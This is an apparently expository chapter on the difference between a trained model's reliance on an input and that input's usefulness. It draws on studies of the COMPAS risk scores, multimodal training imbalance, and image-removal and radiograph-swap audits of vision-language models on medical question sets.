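A trained model can rely heavily on an input that a new model could do without, and it can make little use of an input that would improve its answers. Reliance describes one trained model, while usefulness is how much better a model can do when trained with the input than without it. This difference helps to explain why EVA-02 ranked first when Wang and colleagues masked the encoders of Eagle-X5, but ConvNeXt ranked first when Ding and colleagues left encoders out of training.

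### Three questions about one input

Fisher and colleagues separate three quantities that people often call "importance". The earlier example, in which inputs a and b are copies of one signal, shows how they differ. Suppose a trained model gets every answer right using only a.

| Quantity | Question | Answer for input a |
|---|---|---|
| Model reliance | How much worse does this model do when a carries no information? | 50 points worse |
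| Algorithm reliance | How much worse does a new model do if it trains without a? | No worse, because it can learn to use b |
| Model class reliance | How little, and how much, can an equally good model rely on a? | Anything from 0 to 50 points |

Model class reliance requires a definition of "equally good". Fisher and colleagues choose a reference model, a class of models to compare it with, and a tolerance ε. They then take every model f in the class whose average loss, or risk, is at most ε above that of the reference:

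near-optimal set = all f with R(f) ≤ R(reference) + ε

They call this a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set.

If the top of the range is low, no good model relies much on the component, and a designer can drop it with little loss of performance. If the bottom is high, every good model relies heavily on it. If the bottom is at no reliance, some model in the set performs just as well when the component is scrambled. A predictor without access to the component can then come within ε of the reference, so the component can't be very useful, even if many good models use it.

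Fisher and colleagues applied all three measures to COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but it might do so indirectly through related variables. Using public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the researchers trained models to predict each person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They used 500 defendants for training and the other 2,873 for testing, and set ε at 10% of the loss they had estimated on the training group. The results are ratios of losses, so 1 means no reliance.

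| | Age, prior offences and felony charge | Race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Model reliance of the reference model | 2.78 | 1.09 |
| Algorithm reliance | 1.87 | 0.94 |
| Model class reliance | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.00 to 1.56 |

The reference model hardly used race and sex, and a model trained without them did slightly better, which can easily happen with only 500 training cases. But the range shows that another model could predict the scores about as well and still rely on race and sex enough that scrambling them raises its loss by as much as 56%. Allowing for sampling error raises that limit to 73%.

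Applying the range to COMPAS itself also requires assuming that some near-optimal model in the class relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. Even if the figure for race is low, the scores could still be unfair, because arrest rates differ between racial groups and a record of prior offences can partly stand in for race.

Fisher and colleagues worked out how to compute the range for linear models and some that are more flexible, but left neural networks as an open problem. A practical substitute is to train several networks from different starting weights and mask the component in each. This samples the range, though it may miss both ends.

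### Information that a model can use

Usefulness also has a definition in information theory. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that classical information theory ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. Under the classical theory, an encrypted message contains a great deal of information about an enemy's plans even if nobody can decrypt it.

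*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) gives a similar example. Suppose a document contains a user's hashed password, a scrambled version that is practically impossible to reverse, and later the password itself. A predictor that could try every possible password would find the few that match the hash, but the hash doesn't help any realistic language model predict the password.

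Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a class V of predictors. Let H be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach, where the loss is −log of the probability it gives to the right answer. The usable information that X provides about Y is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

If the model also has another component W, the usable information that X adds is

I(X → Y, beyond W) = H(Y given W) − H(Y given W and X)

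Each term uses the best predictor for its inputs, whereas a masking test uses one fixed model for both sets of predictions. Nobody can search a whole class of neural networks for the best one, so in practice researchers train one model with X and another without it, then compare their losses on new data. This comparison measures algorithm reliance as a difference in log loss.

How much usable information an input provides depends on the class of models that can use it. In the exclusive-or task, the two inputs together determine the answer, but they provide one bit of usable information to a network that can learn the rule and none to a linear model. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses linear models to estimate how much a text adds to a series of past measurements in forecasting. As the paper acknowledges, the result describes what a linear model can extract from one particular representation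 of the text, so a more flexible model might find more.

Processing an input can also make it more useful without adding anything to it, as when a message is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives the example of models learning more easily from learned word representations than from counts of short word sequences. A component that seems useless may therefore only need a better encoder.

### An experiment that ran both tests

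O'Connor and Andreas studied what language models gain from text well before the word they are predicting. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words. Each model received 512 tokens of earlier text, then up to 512 tokens of ordinary text in which it predicted each next token.

They altered only the earlier text, by shuffling it or deleting some of its words, and trained a new model for each alteration. They then calculated what share of the earlier text's usable information the alteration had removed:

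share removed = ( loss with altered text − loss with intact text ) ÷ ( loss with no earlier text − loss with intact text )

The mid-range results cover predictions for the first 256 tokens after the altered text, and the long-range results cover the next 256.

| Change to the earlier text | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Cut into groups of three words and shuffle the groups | 31% | 50% |
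| Shuffle the groups only within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words within each group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace with the 512 tokens that came before it | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling words within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet it removed only 14% of the usable information at mid-range. The last row tests whether distant text helps only by indicating the topic. Replacing that text with other text from the same article, which was usually about the same subject, removed more than half of the benefit.

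Deleting most of the words did surprisingly little damage. At mid-range, models trained on nouns alone lost 20% of the usable information, and models trained on nouns and verbs lost 13%. (The paper's abstract puts the loss for nouns below 15%, which doesn't match the paper's results.) At long range, models trained only on content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted better than models trained on the intact text.

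Deleting words can't add information, but O'Connor and Andreas suspect that it reduced overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text. In a follow-up, they filled the space left by the deleted words with nouns and verbs from further back. Usable information rose by 0.2% at mid-range and fell by 0.6% at long range. This is consistent with overfitting, since the additional words gave the model more accidental details to learn, but the changes are too small to prove much.

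For the other test, they trained one model on intact text and altered the text only at test time. During training, they sometimes replaced part of the earlier text with padding so that the model would be familiar with it. Shuffling within groups of three, or shuffling the groups within sentences, was again among the least harmful changes at mid-range. But deleting words by type now hurt predictions considerably, even for deletions that had removed no usable information in the retraining test.

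A masking study of the finished model would therefore have suggested that words such as "the" and "of" in distant text matter a good deal, but the retraining results show that a model can do without them. The finished model may have relied on these words to interpret the others, or it may have performed worse because the masked text was unlike any it had seen. The test-time results don't show which explanation is right.

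The percentages are also shares of a small total, because extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by only about 4%. The gain from deleting words may not carry over to current language models, since the models tested were small even for 2021 and each was trained on far less text. The contrast between the tests also appears in vision-language models, though. Ding and colleagues' retrained models lost much less performance than Wang and colleagues' masked ones when they had to read text with fewer encoders.

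### Why training can neglect a useful input

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that training on several modalities is greedy, meaning that a network comes to rely on whichever modality it can learn from fastest and then largely stops learning from the others. A plausible reason is that training changes the weights in response to errors. Once one modality is enough to get the training examples right, few errors remain to change how the network uses the others.

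In Wu and colleagues' gesture-recognition network, the colour and depth branches exchange information at six fusion layers. At each layer, the network averages each branch's features into a vector, joins the two vectors, and uses them to compute how strongly to scale each feature in both branches. To mask one branch's signal to the other, the researchers put the average vector into this calculation.

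The colour branch's 63% loss of accuracy gives depth a utilization rate of 0.63, and the depth branch's 1% loss gives colour a rate of 0.01. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model relies almost entirely on depth. But the network averages both branches' outputs to produce its final answer, so the rates measure how much each branch uses the other, not how much the final answer depends on colour.

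To test the hypothesis, they trained 60 gesture networks with various starting weights and learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights). The difference between the two utilization rates averaged about 0.4 in favour of depth. When they gave both branches the same modality, the difference was as likely to favour one branch as the other, and averaged about zero. Identical inputs are equally useful, so any imbalance in one of those networks must come from chance in its training.

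In another task, networks recognized three-dimensional objects from a front view and a rear view. The views were almost equally useful, since networks trained on one view alone reached 89% and 88% accuracy. Yet when Wu and colleagues increased a penalty that pushes weights toward zero, the networks relied on the two views more unevenly. The pictures were the same throughout, so the change came from the training setting alone.

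The gesture results are weaker evidence that greedy training wastes useful information. Wu and colleagues developed a method that tracks how fast the network learns from each modality and gives the slower one extra training steps. In gesture networks trained from scratch, it raised accuracy only from 79.8% to 80.2%, a gain within the variation between runs.

*MILES* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025) provides a clearer case. It tests a related training method that compares how much each modality contributes after each pass through the data and, if the gap is too large, reduces the learning rate for the dominant one. One task was to recognize six emotions from a recording of an actor's voice and a single video frame. The paper reports the accuracy of the combined network and of classifiers attached to each of its encoders.

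| Training | Sound and video together | Sound encoder | Video encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | – | 61.9% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary joint training | 62.6% | 58.2% | 26.6% |
| MILES | 75.1% | 59.9% | 60.8% |

Video alone was nearly as informative as sound alone, but the video encoder learned very little in ordinary joint training. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout redefine a modality's utilization rate, without masking, as the share of the joint accuracy that the other encoder can't reach by itself. Video's rate was 7% after ordinary training and 20% after training with MILES.

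MILES also adds a separate training signal for each encoder, so its gains don't come from the learning-rate adjustment alone. On another dataset, this signal alone raised the accuracy of the weaker encoder from 29.8% to about 58%, and the full method raised it to 75.1%. Two older balancing methods also brought the emotion network above 71%, which makes it more likely that the neglected video was useful.

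Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See-Saw Modality Balance*, also link reliance to learning speed. They replaced either the image or the text with empty values in trained models. Blanking the image hurt performance more when the task was to classify food, and blanking the text hurt more when the task was to detect hateful memes. In both cases, the loss for the more important modality had fallen faster during training.

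Their model predicted film genres from posters and plot summaries, and blanking either input reduced its performance by a similar amount. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout used the same film data and found a large imbalance. Their ordinary joint network scored 63.3, while its text encoder alone scored 62.5 and its image encoder alone scored 27.9. The two studies used different networks and measures, so both results could be right, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat reliance as a fixed property of a dataset.

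### A shortcut that fails outside the training data

An input can be useful on the data a developer has and harmful elsewhere. Wu and colleagues show this with pairs of images of the same handwritten digit, one grey and one coloured. In the training data, the colour is strongly linked to the digit, so a network can identify most digits from colour without learning their shapes, but the link is weak in the test data.

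A network trained only on the grey images scored 99% on the test data, and one trained only on the coloured images scored 41%. The network trained on both scored 45%, even though it received the same grey images as the first. It had learned the shortcut and neglected the shapes. With balanced training, it scored 91%.

Neither masking nor retraining will reveal such a shortcut if the test data contain it too. Masking the coloured image would lower the score, and a network trained without it might do slightly worse, so colour would appear both important and useful. The problem shows up only on data in which colour and digit are no longer linked, so any claim that an input is useful has to specify the data.

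### What to do in each case

A component may be relied on or not, and useful or not, which gives four combinations.

| Relied on | Useful | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Age and prior offences, in models that predict COMPAS scores | Keep it, and prepare for cases where it is missing or wrong |
| Yes | No | Colour, in the digit network | Train a new model without it |
| No | Yes | Video, in the emotion network | Change the training before giving up the input |
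| No | No | SAM, in Eagle-X5 | Consider leaving it out of the next version |

When a model relies on a useful input, the masking score indicates how much the model's performance would suffer if that input failed. A hospital that finds a large drop in performance when it masks a blood test might check the quality of that test more carefully, or train a second model for patients who haven't had it.

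When a trained model relies on an input that isn't useful, masking that input without retraining is usually a mistake. In Yu and colleagues' work on molecules, masking mass spectrometry made the trained model much less accurate, but training without it produced a much more accurate model. Removing the measurement therefore helped only when the model was retrained.

A useful input that the model hardly relies on is the easiest to misjudge. A developer who masked the video in the emotion network and saw little change might remove the camera and lose the chance of a 12-point improvement. Training a model on that input alone is a quick check. If that model does well, the input contains information that the joint model may have missed, although the other inputs might already supply the same information.

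Masking SAM, the image-outlining encoder, made almost no difference to Eagle-X5's overall score, and leaving it out of training made almost no difference either. Before removing such a component, a developer should also mask it together with others, in case it is a backup for them.

### Is retraining the true test?

Some researchers argue that masking a finished model's inputs is not enough. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), a revised version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, states in its subtitle that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

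Retraining the model without an input is the better test for someone designing a new system. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (Pagliaro and La Barbera, 2026) reviews how astronomers pick out gamma rays from a much larger number of other particles, and reports that features based on the timing of the images make this considerably easier. An astronomer deciding whether to compute such features wants to know whether the next model will be better with them. Retraining also avoids giving a model inputs unlike any it was trained on.

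But retraining answers the question by studying a different model. The revised paper includes a formula that shows how a linear regression changes when it loses a variable. Suppose the original model gives variable j the coefficient βj, and the best linear prediction of that variable from the others gives variable k the coefficient γk. After retraining without j, the coefficient of variable k becomes

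new βk = old βk + γk × βj

When a model is retrained without a variable, the remaining variables replace as much of the lost information as they can. For example, let the outcome be x1 + x2 plus noise, where both variables have an average of 0, a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The original model gives each a coefficient of 1. Replacing x2 with its average raises the squared error by 1. A model retrained without x2 gives x1 a coefficient of 1.9, and its squared error is only 0.19 higher than the original's. The 0.19 measures how useful x2 is when x1 is available, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know what happens to the original model when the sensor for x2 fails.

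*RouteAlign* (2026), which presents a method for choosing among language-model services, removes groups of features and refits a regression each time. It notes that refitting lets the remaining estimates compensate in the same way, so the change measures what the removed features add to those that stay.

An audit has to examine the model in use. Even if a new model can predict COMPAS scores without using race, COMPAS itself may still use race. Similarly, a robot policy trained without instructions may complete its tasks, but this doesn't show whether a policy trained with instructions follows them.

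Retraining isn't a perfect measure of usefulness either, because the result depends on how well the training works. In the emotion task, adding video to sound improved accuracy by 0.7 points with ordinary training, which is well within chance on a test set of 1,116 clips, but by 13.2 points with MILES. A small difference after retraining shows that the model gained little from the component with that training procedure. It might gain more with a better one.

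Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reached a similar conclusion about two ways of calculating Shapley values. One replaces the missing inputs without regard to those still present, and the other uses values that fit them. They argue that neither is better in general. A credit applicant needs to know which inputs affected this lender's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes involved in a disease uses the model only as a tool for finding relationships in the data.

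## Do vision-language models use the image?

Vision-language models usually use the image, but they also answer many questions correctly without it. The drop in accuracy when an evaluator removes the image depends on the questions, what replaces the image, and how often the model refuses to answer.

This concern predates today's models. In early datasets of questions about photographs, a system could answer many of the questions from the wording alone. For instance, the answer to "How many" questions was usually "2". Researchers therefore rearranged one of these datasets into VQA-CP, in which the common answers differ between the training and test data.

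To compute their perceptual score, Gat and colleagues shuffled the images among the questions for three models tested on VQA-CP. The most accurate model, CSS, scored 57.9% with the right images and lost 21.4 points when they were shuffled, while the two less accurate models lost 24.3 and 25.1. On yes-or-no questions, CSS scored 83.1% with the right images and 82.5% with shuffled ones.

CSS creates extra training examples by masking an object or a word and assigning a new answer, which also changes how often each answer occurs in training. For questions that begin with "has", "yes" was never the right answer in the original training data but nearly always was in the test data. The extra examples made half of the training answers to these questions "yes", and CSS then answered "yes" to every such question in the test. Gat and colleagues trained an older model, LMH, on the new mix of answers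 without altering any image or question. LMH's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, so the mix of answers explains nearly all of CSS's advantage.

They report that more accurate models consistently rely less on images across four datasets, but their results clearly support this only for VQA-CP. On VQAv2, the dataset behind VQA-CP, the most accurate of four models also lost the most points. On SocialIQ, a set of questions about social situations in videos, the better of two models lost 3.0 points when they shuffled the videos, and the weaker one lost 1.1. Models hardly need the videos to answer SocialIQ's questions. A classifier given only the proposed answer scored 68.7%, compared with 64.8% for the original model with all its inputs. True answers tended to be positive in tone and false ones negative.

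### Questions chosen because they need the image

One way to rule out such shortcuts is to select questions that nobody should be able to answer without the picture. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that clinicians agreed required the image. The text of some was little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing would score 20%.

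Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 66.3% to 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67.4% to 37.1%, and OpenAI o3's from 61.7% to 37.7%. A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored 33.7% without the images. These models clearly used the images, but something else also helped them, since they scored well above chance without the images.

When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20.0%, exactly what guessing would give. With images, its score rose to 90.9%, because the wrong options were now easier to rule out. Without images, GPT-5 had apparently used the original set of options as a clue, or had memorized some of the questions, many of which are public.

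GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images, far below chance, because it often refused to answer and Gu and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. They also removed the images from larger sets of NEJM questions and similar questions from the medical journal JAMA.

| Model | NEJM, with image | Without | Drop | JAMA, with image | Without | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 13.3 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 3.7 |
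| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 14.9 | 84.8% | 74.9% | 9.9 |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 13.9 | 84.8% | 82.7% | 2.1 |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 9.4 | 80.5% | 78.4% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 29.6 | 69.9% | 68.9% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 7.9 | 38.2% | 32.6% | 5.6 |

GPT-4o had the largest drop of the six models on NEJM and the smallest on JAMA. Refusals probably account for part of the NEJM drop, so it is not evidence that GPT-4o relied on those images twice as much as GPT-5 did.

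### How refusals distort the score

Refusing to diagnose a missing radiograph is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the image affects a model's answers when it has one. If refusals count as wrong, a model that refused 91% of the questions and got 37% of the rest right would score about 3.4%.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with the images. Without them, it refuses 60 questions and answers 40, getting 30 right. With the images, it got 34 of those same 40 right. If the evaluator requires an answer to the other 60, still without the images, the model guesses 12 correctly.

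| Treatment of refusals | With image | Without image | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Leave them out of the masked score only | 70% | 75% | −5 points |
| Leave those questions out of both scores | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Insist on a guess | 70% | 42% | 28 points |

Counting refusals as wrong shows how many correct answers a user would lose if the image failed to arrive. Excluding refused questions from both scores gives a fair comparison, but only on questions the model answered without the image, which are likely to be the ones that need it least. It can also leave very little data. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 gave empty replies to 78.9% of the questions without images and 38.4% with them. Only 805 of the 4,751 questions had usable answers in both runs.

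Requiring a guess keeps every question in the test but changes the prompt. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without the images. Its accuracy was lower when they told it the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. They suggest that the model works differently when it is guessing, though they did not examine its internals. Because two tests that both remove the image can give different scores, evaluators should report the prompt and the number of refusals alongside the accuracy.

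### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

Replacing the image with a different real one avoids most refusals. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) audited eight systems with public weights this way. Five received an image and a question: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Mistral-Small-4-119B, and two medical models, MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. Two more, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the question. The eighth, a simple classifier on top of the image encoder RAD-DINO, received only the image.

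The audit has 2,548 yes-or-no questions. In 452 of them, the finding asked about, such as pneumonia, is present and a radiologist has marked its location. Another 1,400 also ask about a finding, which is present in 650 and absent in 750. The remaining 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the radiograph accurately.

For the 1,852 questions about findings, Lotfinia and colleagues made two swaps. The same-label swap uses another patient's radiograph for which the right answer is the same. The opposite-label swap uses one for which the right answer is reversed. They then looked only at questions that the system had originally answered correctly and calculated:

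unrelated-image answer rate = share of correct answers that stay the same under the same-label swap

opposite-label flip rate = share of correct answers that change under the opposite-label swap

swap premium = flip rate − (100% − unrelated-image answer rate)

The premium is the percentage of answers that change under the opposite-label swap minus the percentage that change under the same-label swap, where only the patient changes. A perfect reader would score 100 points because it would change every answer under the first swap and none under the second. A system that always gives the same answer would score zero.

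| System | Kept, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Both text-only models | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Lotfinia and colleagues sorted the systems into three groups, using a rule they fixed before running the opposite-label swap. Four systems use the image. LLaVA-Med-7B ignores it and answers "yes" to every question, and the text-only models are grouped with it because they receive no image. Mistral-Small-4-119B is "unstable" because it changes some answers when the radiograph is swapped, but about as often when the new radiograph has the same label as when it has the opposite one. The groups were the same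 on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection from another hospital.

When the radiograph is replaced with one that shows the opposite, the systems that use the image still repeat about half of the answers that were correct for the original. Much of this failure to change may come from misreading the new radiograph rather than from the text, because the RAD-DINO classifier receives no text and still repeats 40% of its correct answers.

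### Hiding the evidence

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8% of Gemma's, 17.5% of Qwen's, and 6.3% of the RAD-DINO classifier's. A black rectangle is unusual, so they repeated the test with a rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the image.

When the rectangle was in a far corner, 3% to 10% of the three vision-language models' correct answers changed. When it was in a comparable part of the chest, usually the mirror image of the marked region, 10% to 15% changed. Subtracting this second figure leaves an effect of about 20 points for Gemma, 18 for MedGemma, and 4 for Qwen. Using the corner rectangle as the control instead would have produced an effect of 28 points for MedGemma.

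A low figure doesn't prove that a system ignores the evidence, because the rest of the radiograph may also show the disease. The RAD-DINO classifier, for example, has the largest swap premium but almost the smallest response to hidden regions. Hiding the marked region also had very different effects on two radiologists who read some of the same images, changing 38.4% of one's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. The marked regions are also imperfect. When two radiologists rated a sample of 120, one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did.

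The models' confidence did not indicate whether an answer depended on the marked region. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the region was hidden and 99.7% for those that did not.

### One model, four estimates

The audit also removed the radiograph or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat. For Qwen3-VL-32B, these tests and the swaps suggest very different levels of reliance on the radiograph.

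| What replaces the radiograph | Correct answers that Qwen keeps |
|---|---|
| Another radiograph, same label | 74% |
| Nothing | 64% |
| Another radiograph, opposite label | 52% |
| Noise or a cat | about 41% |

When its image was replaced with noise or a picture of a cat, Qwen answered "no" to every question about a finding, so its accuracy depended entirely on how often "no" was correct. On the 452 questions where the finding is present, its accuracy would fall from 72% to zero, and the model would seem to rely completely on the image. On a set where the finding is always absent, its accuracy would rise to 100%, and the image would seem harmful.

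Other systems responded differently without a radiograph. With no image, Gemma declined every question about a finding. When given the cat image, it replied "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest" 1,562 times. The RAD-DINO classifier, which cannot decline, answered "yes" to 84% of the questions when given the cat image. We can learn little from these responses about how each system treats a real radiograph.

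### Accurate without the image

MedGemma-27B-text received no radiographs but scored 55.3% on the full set of questions. That is below Gemma (68.8%), Qwen (65.0%) and MedGemma-1.5-4B (58.2%), but above LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%), which did receive the radiographs. On the 452 questions where the finding is always present, MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8%, about 4.5 points better than Gemma on the questions that both answered.

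It did this by answering "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. On questions where "yes" is always right, answering "yes" every time would score 100%. On the 1,400 mixed questions, the same tendency gave it a score of 46.4%, worse than the 53.6% it would have got by always answering "no".

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a system's accuracy on the "yes" cases with its accuracy on the "no" cases, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions that need the radiograph, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 63.4% and the text-only model's was 53.0%. On the questions that both answered, the gap was 10.4 points. That gap is better evidence than Gemma's 68.8% accuracy that Gemma uses the image.

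Refusals also affect these figures, because the audit leaves them out. MedGemma-27B-text declined 251 of the questions about report sentences and asked for the image. Counting all its non-answers as wrong would lower its overall score from 55.3% to 49.8%.

### Why a swap tests more than removal

Removing an image shows what a model does without one, and it may refuse, guess, or give a default answer. The opposite-label swap replaces the image with a real radiograph that has the opposite label, so the model still has a normal task. If its answer changes to match the new label, something in the image must have caused the change, because the question is the same.

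When the new radiograph had the opposite label, Mistral changed 15.0% of the answers it had got right. It changed almost as many, 13.6%, when the label stayed the same, so most of the 15.0% was not due to the label. The same-label swap is a necessary control because the 15.0% alone might look like modest use of the image.

Swapping radiographs can still give misleading results. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the new radiographs only on the finding in question, so a model might respond to a tube or pacemaker that often accompanies the disease. Software also extracted the labels from the written reports, and some will be wrong. An ideal test would use two versions of one radiograph that differ only in the finding.

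Gu and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that fitted a wrong option, which became the new right answer. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5 and from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gu and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models rely on memorized links between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret. The results are also evidence of image use. If GPT-5 had ignored the images and repeated its original answers, it could have been right only on the roughly 17% of questions it originally got wrong. It must therefore have changed its answer to fit the new image on at least a third of the questions.

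### Is it the benchmark or the model?

If removing the image lowers a model's score only slightly, the questions may not need the image, or the model may fail to use an image that would help. Testing several models on the same questions helps to distinguish these two cases, because if some models gain a great deal from the images, the questions must need them.

In Xun and colleagues' study of Japanese licensing examinations, gains and losses from the images nearly cancelled for most of the medical models tested, including Hulu-Med 4B. Images typically turned 8% to 14% of these models' answers from wrong to right and 6% to 10% from right to wrong. For Hulu-Med 14B, the losses were slightly larger than the gains, at 9.7% against 8.7%.

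On the same question set, images changed 22% to 28% of answers from wrong to right for the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, and fewer than 6% from right to wrong, so the questions do not explain the medical models' results. When the answer options were pictures, the medical models scored no better than chance, so their changed answers may have had little to do with what the images showed.

The gain from images also varied by profession. For commercial models, images added only 5.7 points on the physicians' examination, where the text often describes the patient in enough detail to suggest the answer. They added 39.8 points on the public health nurses' examination, which relies on charts and tables, though it had only 36 questions. The medical models gained less than 8 points on every examination. A small gain on the nurses' questions therefore suggests that a model isn't using the charts, but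 a small gain on the physicians' questions is weak evidence about whether it uses images.

Human scores can serve as a comparison too. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026) tests whether models understand the behaviour of groups. Removing the images lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points on average, which the paper calls a sign of "severe visual blindness". But human participants' scores fell by only 4.0 points, so most of these questions hardly need the images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses a benchmark designed to depend on the image. Removing the image lowered the scores of six open models by between 34 and 61 points on the basic questions.

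Training a text-only model on a benchmark's own questions is a more demanding test of whether the benchmark needs its images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, with 3 billion weights, on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest radiographs, without the radiographs. On new test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The result shows that patterns in the text are enough for a top score, but it doesn't show that the other models ignore the radiographs, because they had not had this training.

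### Sorting the questions one by one

Most benchmarks mix questions that need the image with others that don't. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, sort individual questions into four types: those people can answer from either the image or the text alone, from the image only, from the text only, or only from both together.

To obtain human labels, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of the benchmarks ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. Five people answered each question with the image and the options but not the question text, and five answered it with the text but not the image. Zhang and colleagues counted an input as sufficient if at least three of the five people given it were right. One question asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with Wyoming highlighted, so either input is enough. Another asks which object has a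 green blanket on its back and offers a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building.

A simple way to sort questions automatically is to compare how often models answer each one correctly with the image, the text, both or neither. This matched the human labels 41.5% of the time, compared with 25.0% for random labels. Zhang and colleagues' method matched them 61.3% of the time. It combines the models' answers with a separate estimate of how much information about the answer the image and the text contain, and allows for differences in the models' ability.

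The simple comparison does poorly partly because it confuses what a question requires with what the models can do. If none of the models can read a molecular diagram, a question that the diagram alone would answer may appear to need more than the diagram. Zhang and colleagues' method has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The human labels are also uncertain, because on a question with two options, the majority of five people guessing at random will be correct half the time.

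Removing every question that some model answers correctly without the image is also too crude. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and discarded 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions. Many of the discarded questions may therefore have needed the image.

### The newest general models

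Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Without images, these models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This ratio exaggerates how much they can do from text, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance level first:

corrected retention = ( accuracy without image − chance ) ÷ ( accuracy with image − chance )

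On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without. Without images, it kept 67% of its accuracy by the simple ratio, but 52% after correcting for chance. The corrected figure becomes unstable when a model barely beats chance even with the image.

Asadi and colleagues also state that every model got more of its accuracy from text than from images on every benchmark, but their results include exceptions. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and 77.8% with them, so the images added 39.9 percentage points, slightly more than the text alone provided.

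On the same benchmark, the measured gain from images depends heavily on which models are tested. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that images added only 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM across five models, against 77.3 points on DocVQA, where the answers are in scanned documents. In the other study, images added 22 points on MedXpertQA-MM for GPT-5.1 and 40 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the 1.2 points don't mean its images are unnecessary. That figure is lower partly because the models were different, and most of them had a length limit that cut some answers off.

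In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of 28 recent models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They wrote 1,116 questions about laboratory results and tried to exclude any that could be answered from the text alone. Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy. The average fell by 14.5 points from about 36%, so the models kept roughly three fifths of their accuracy without the images.

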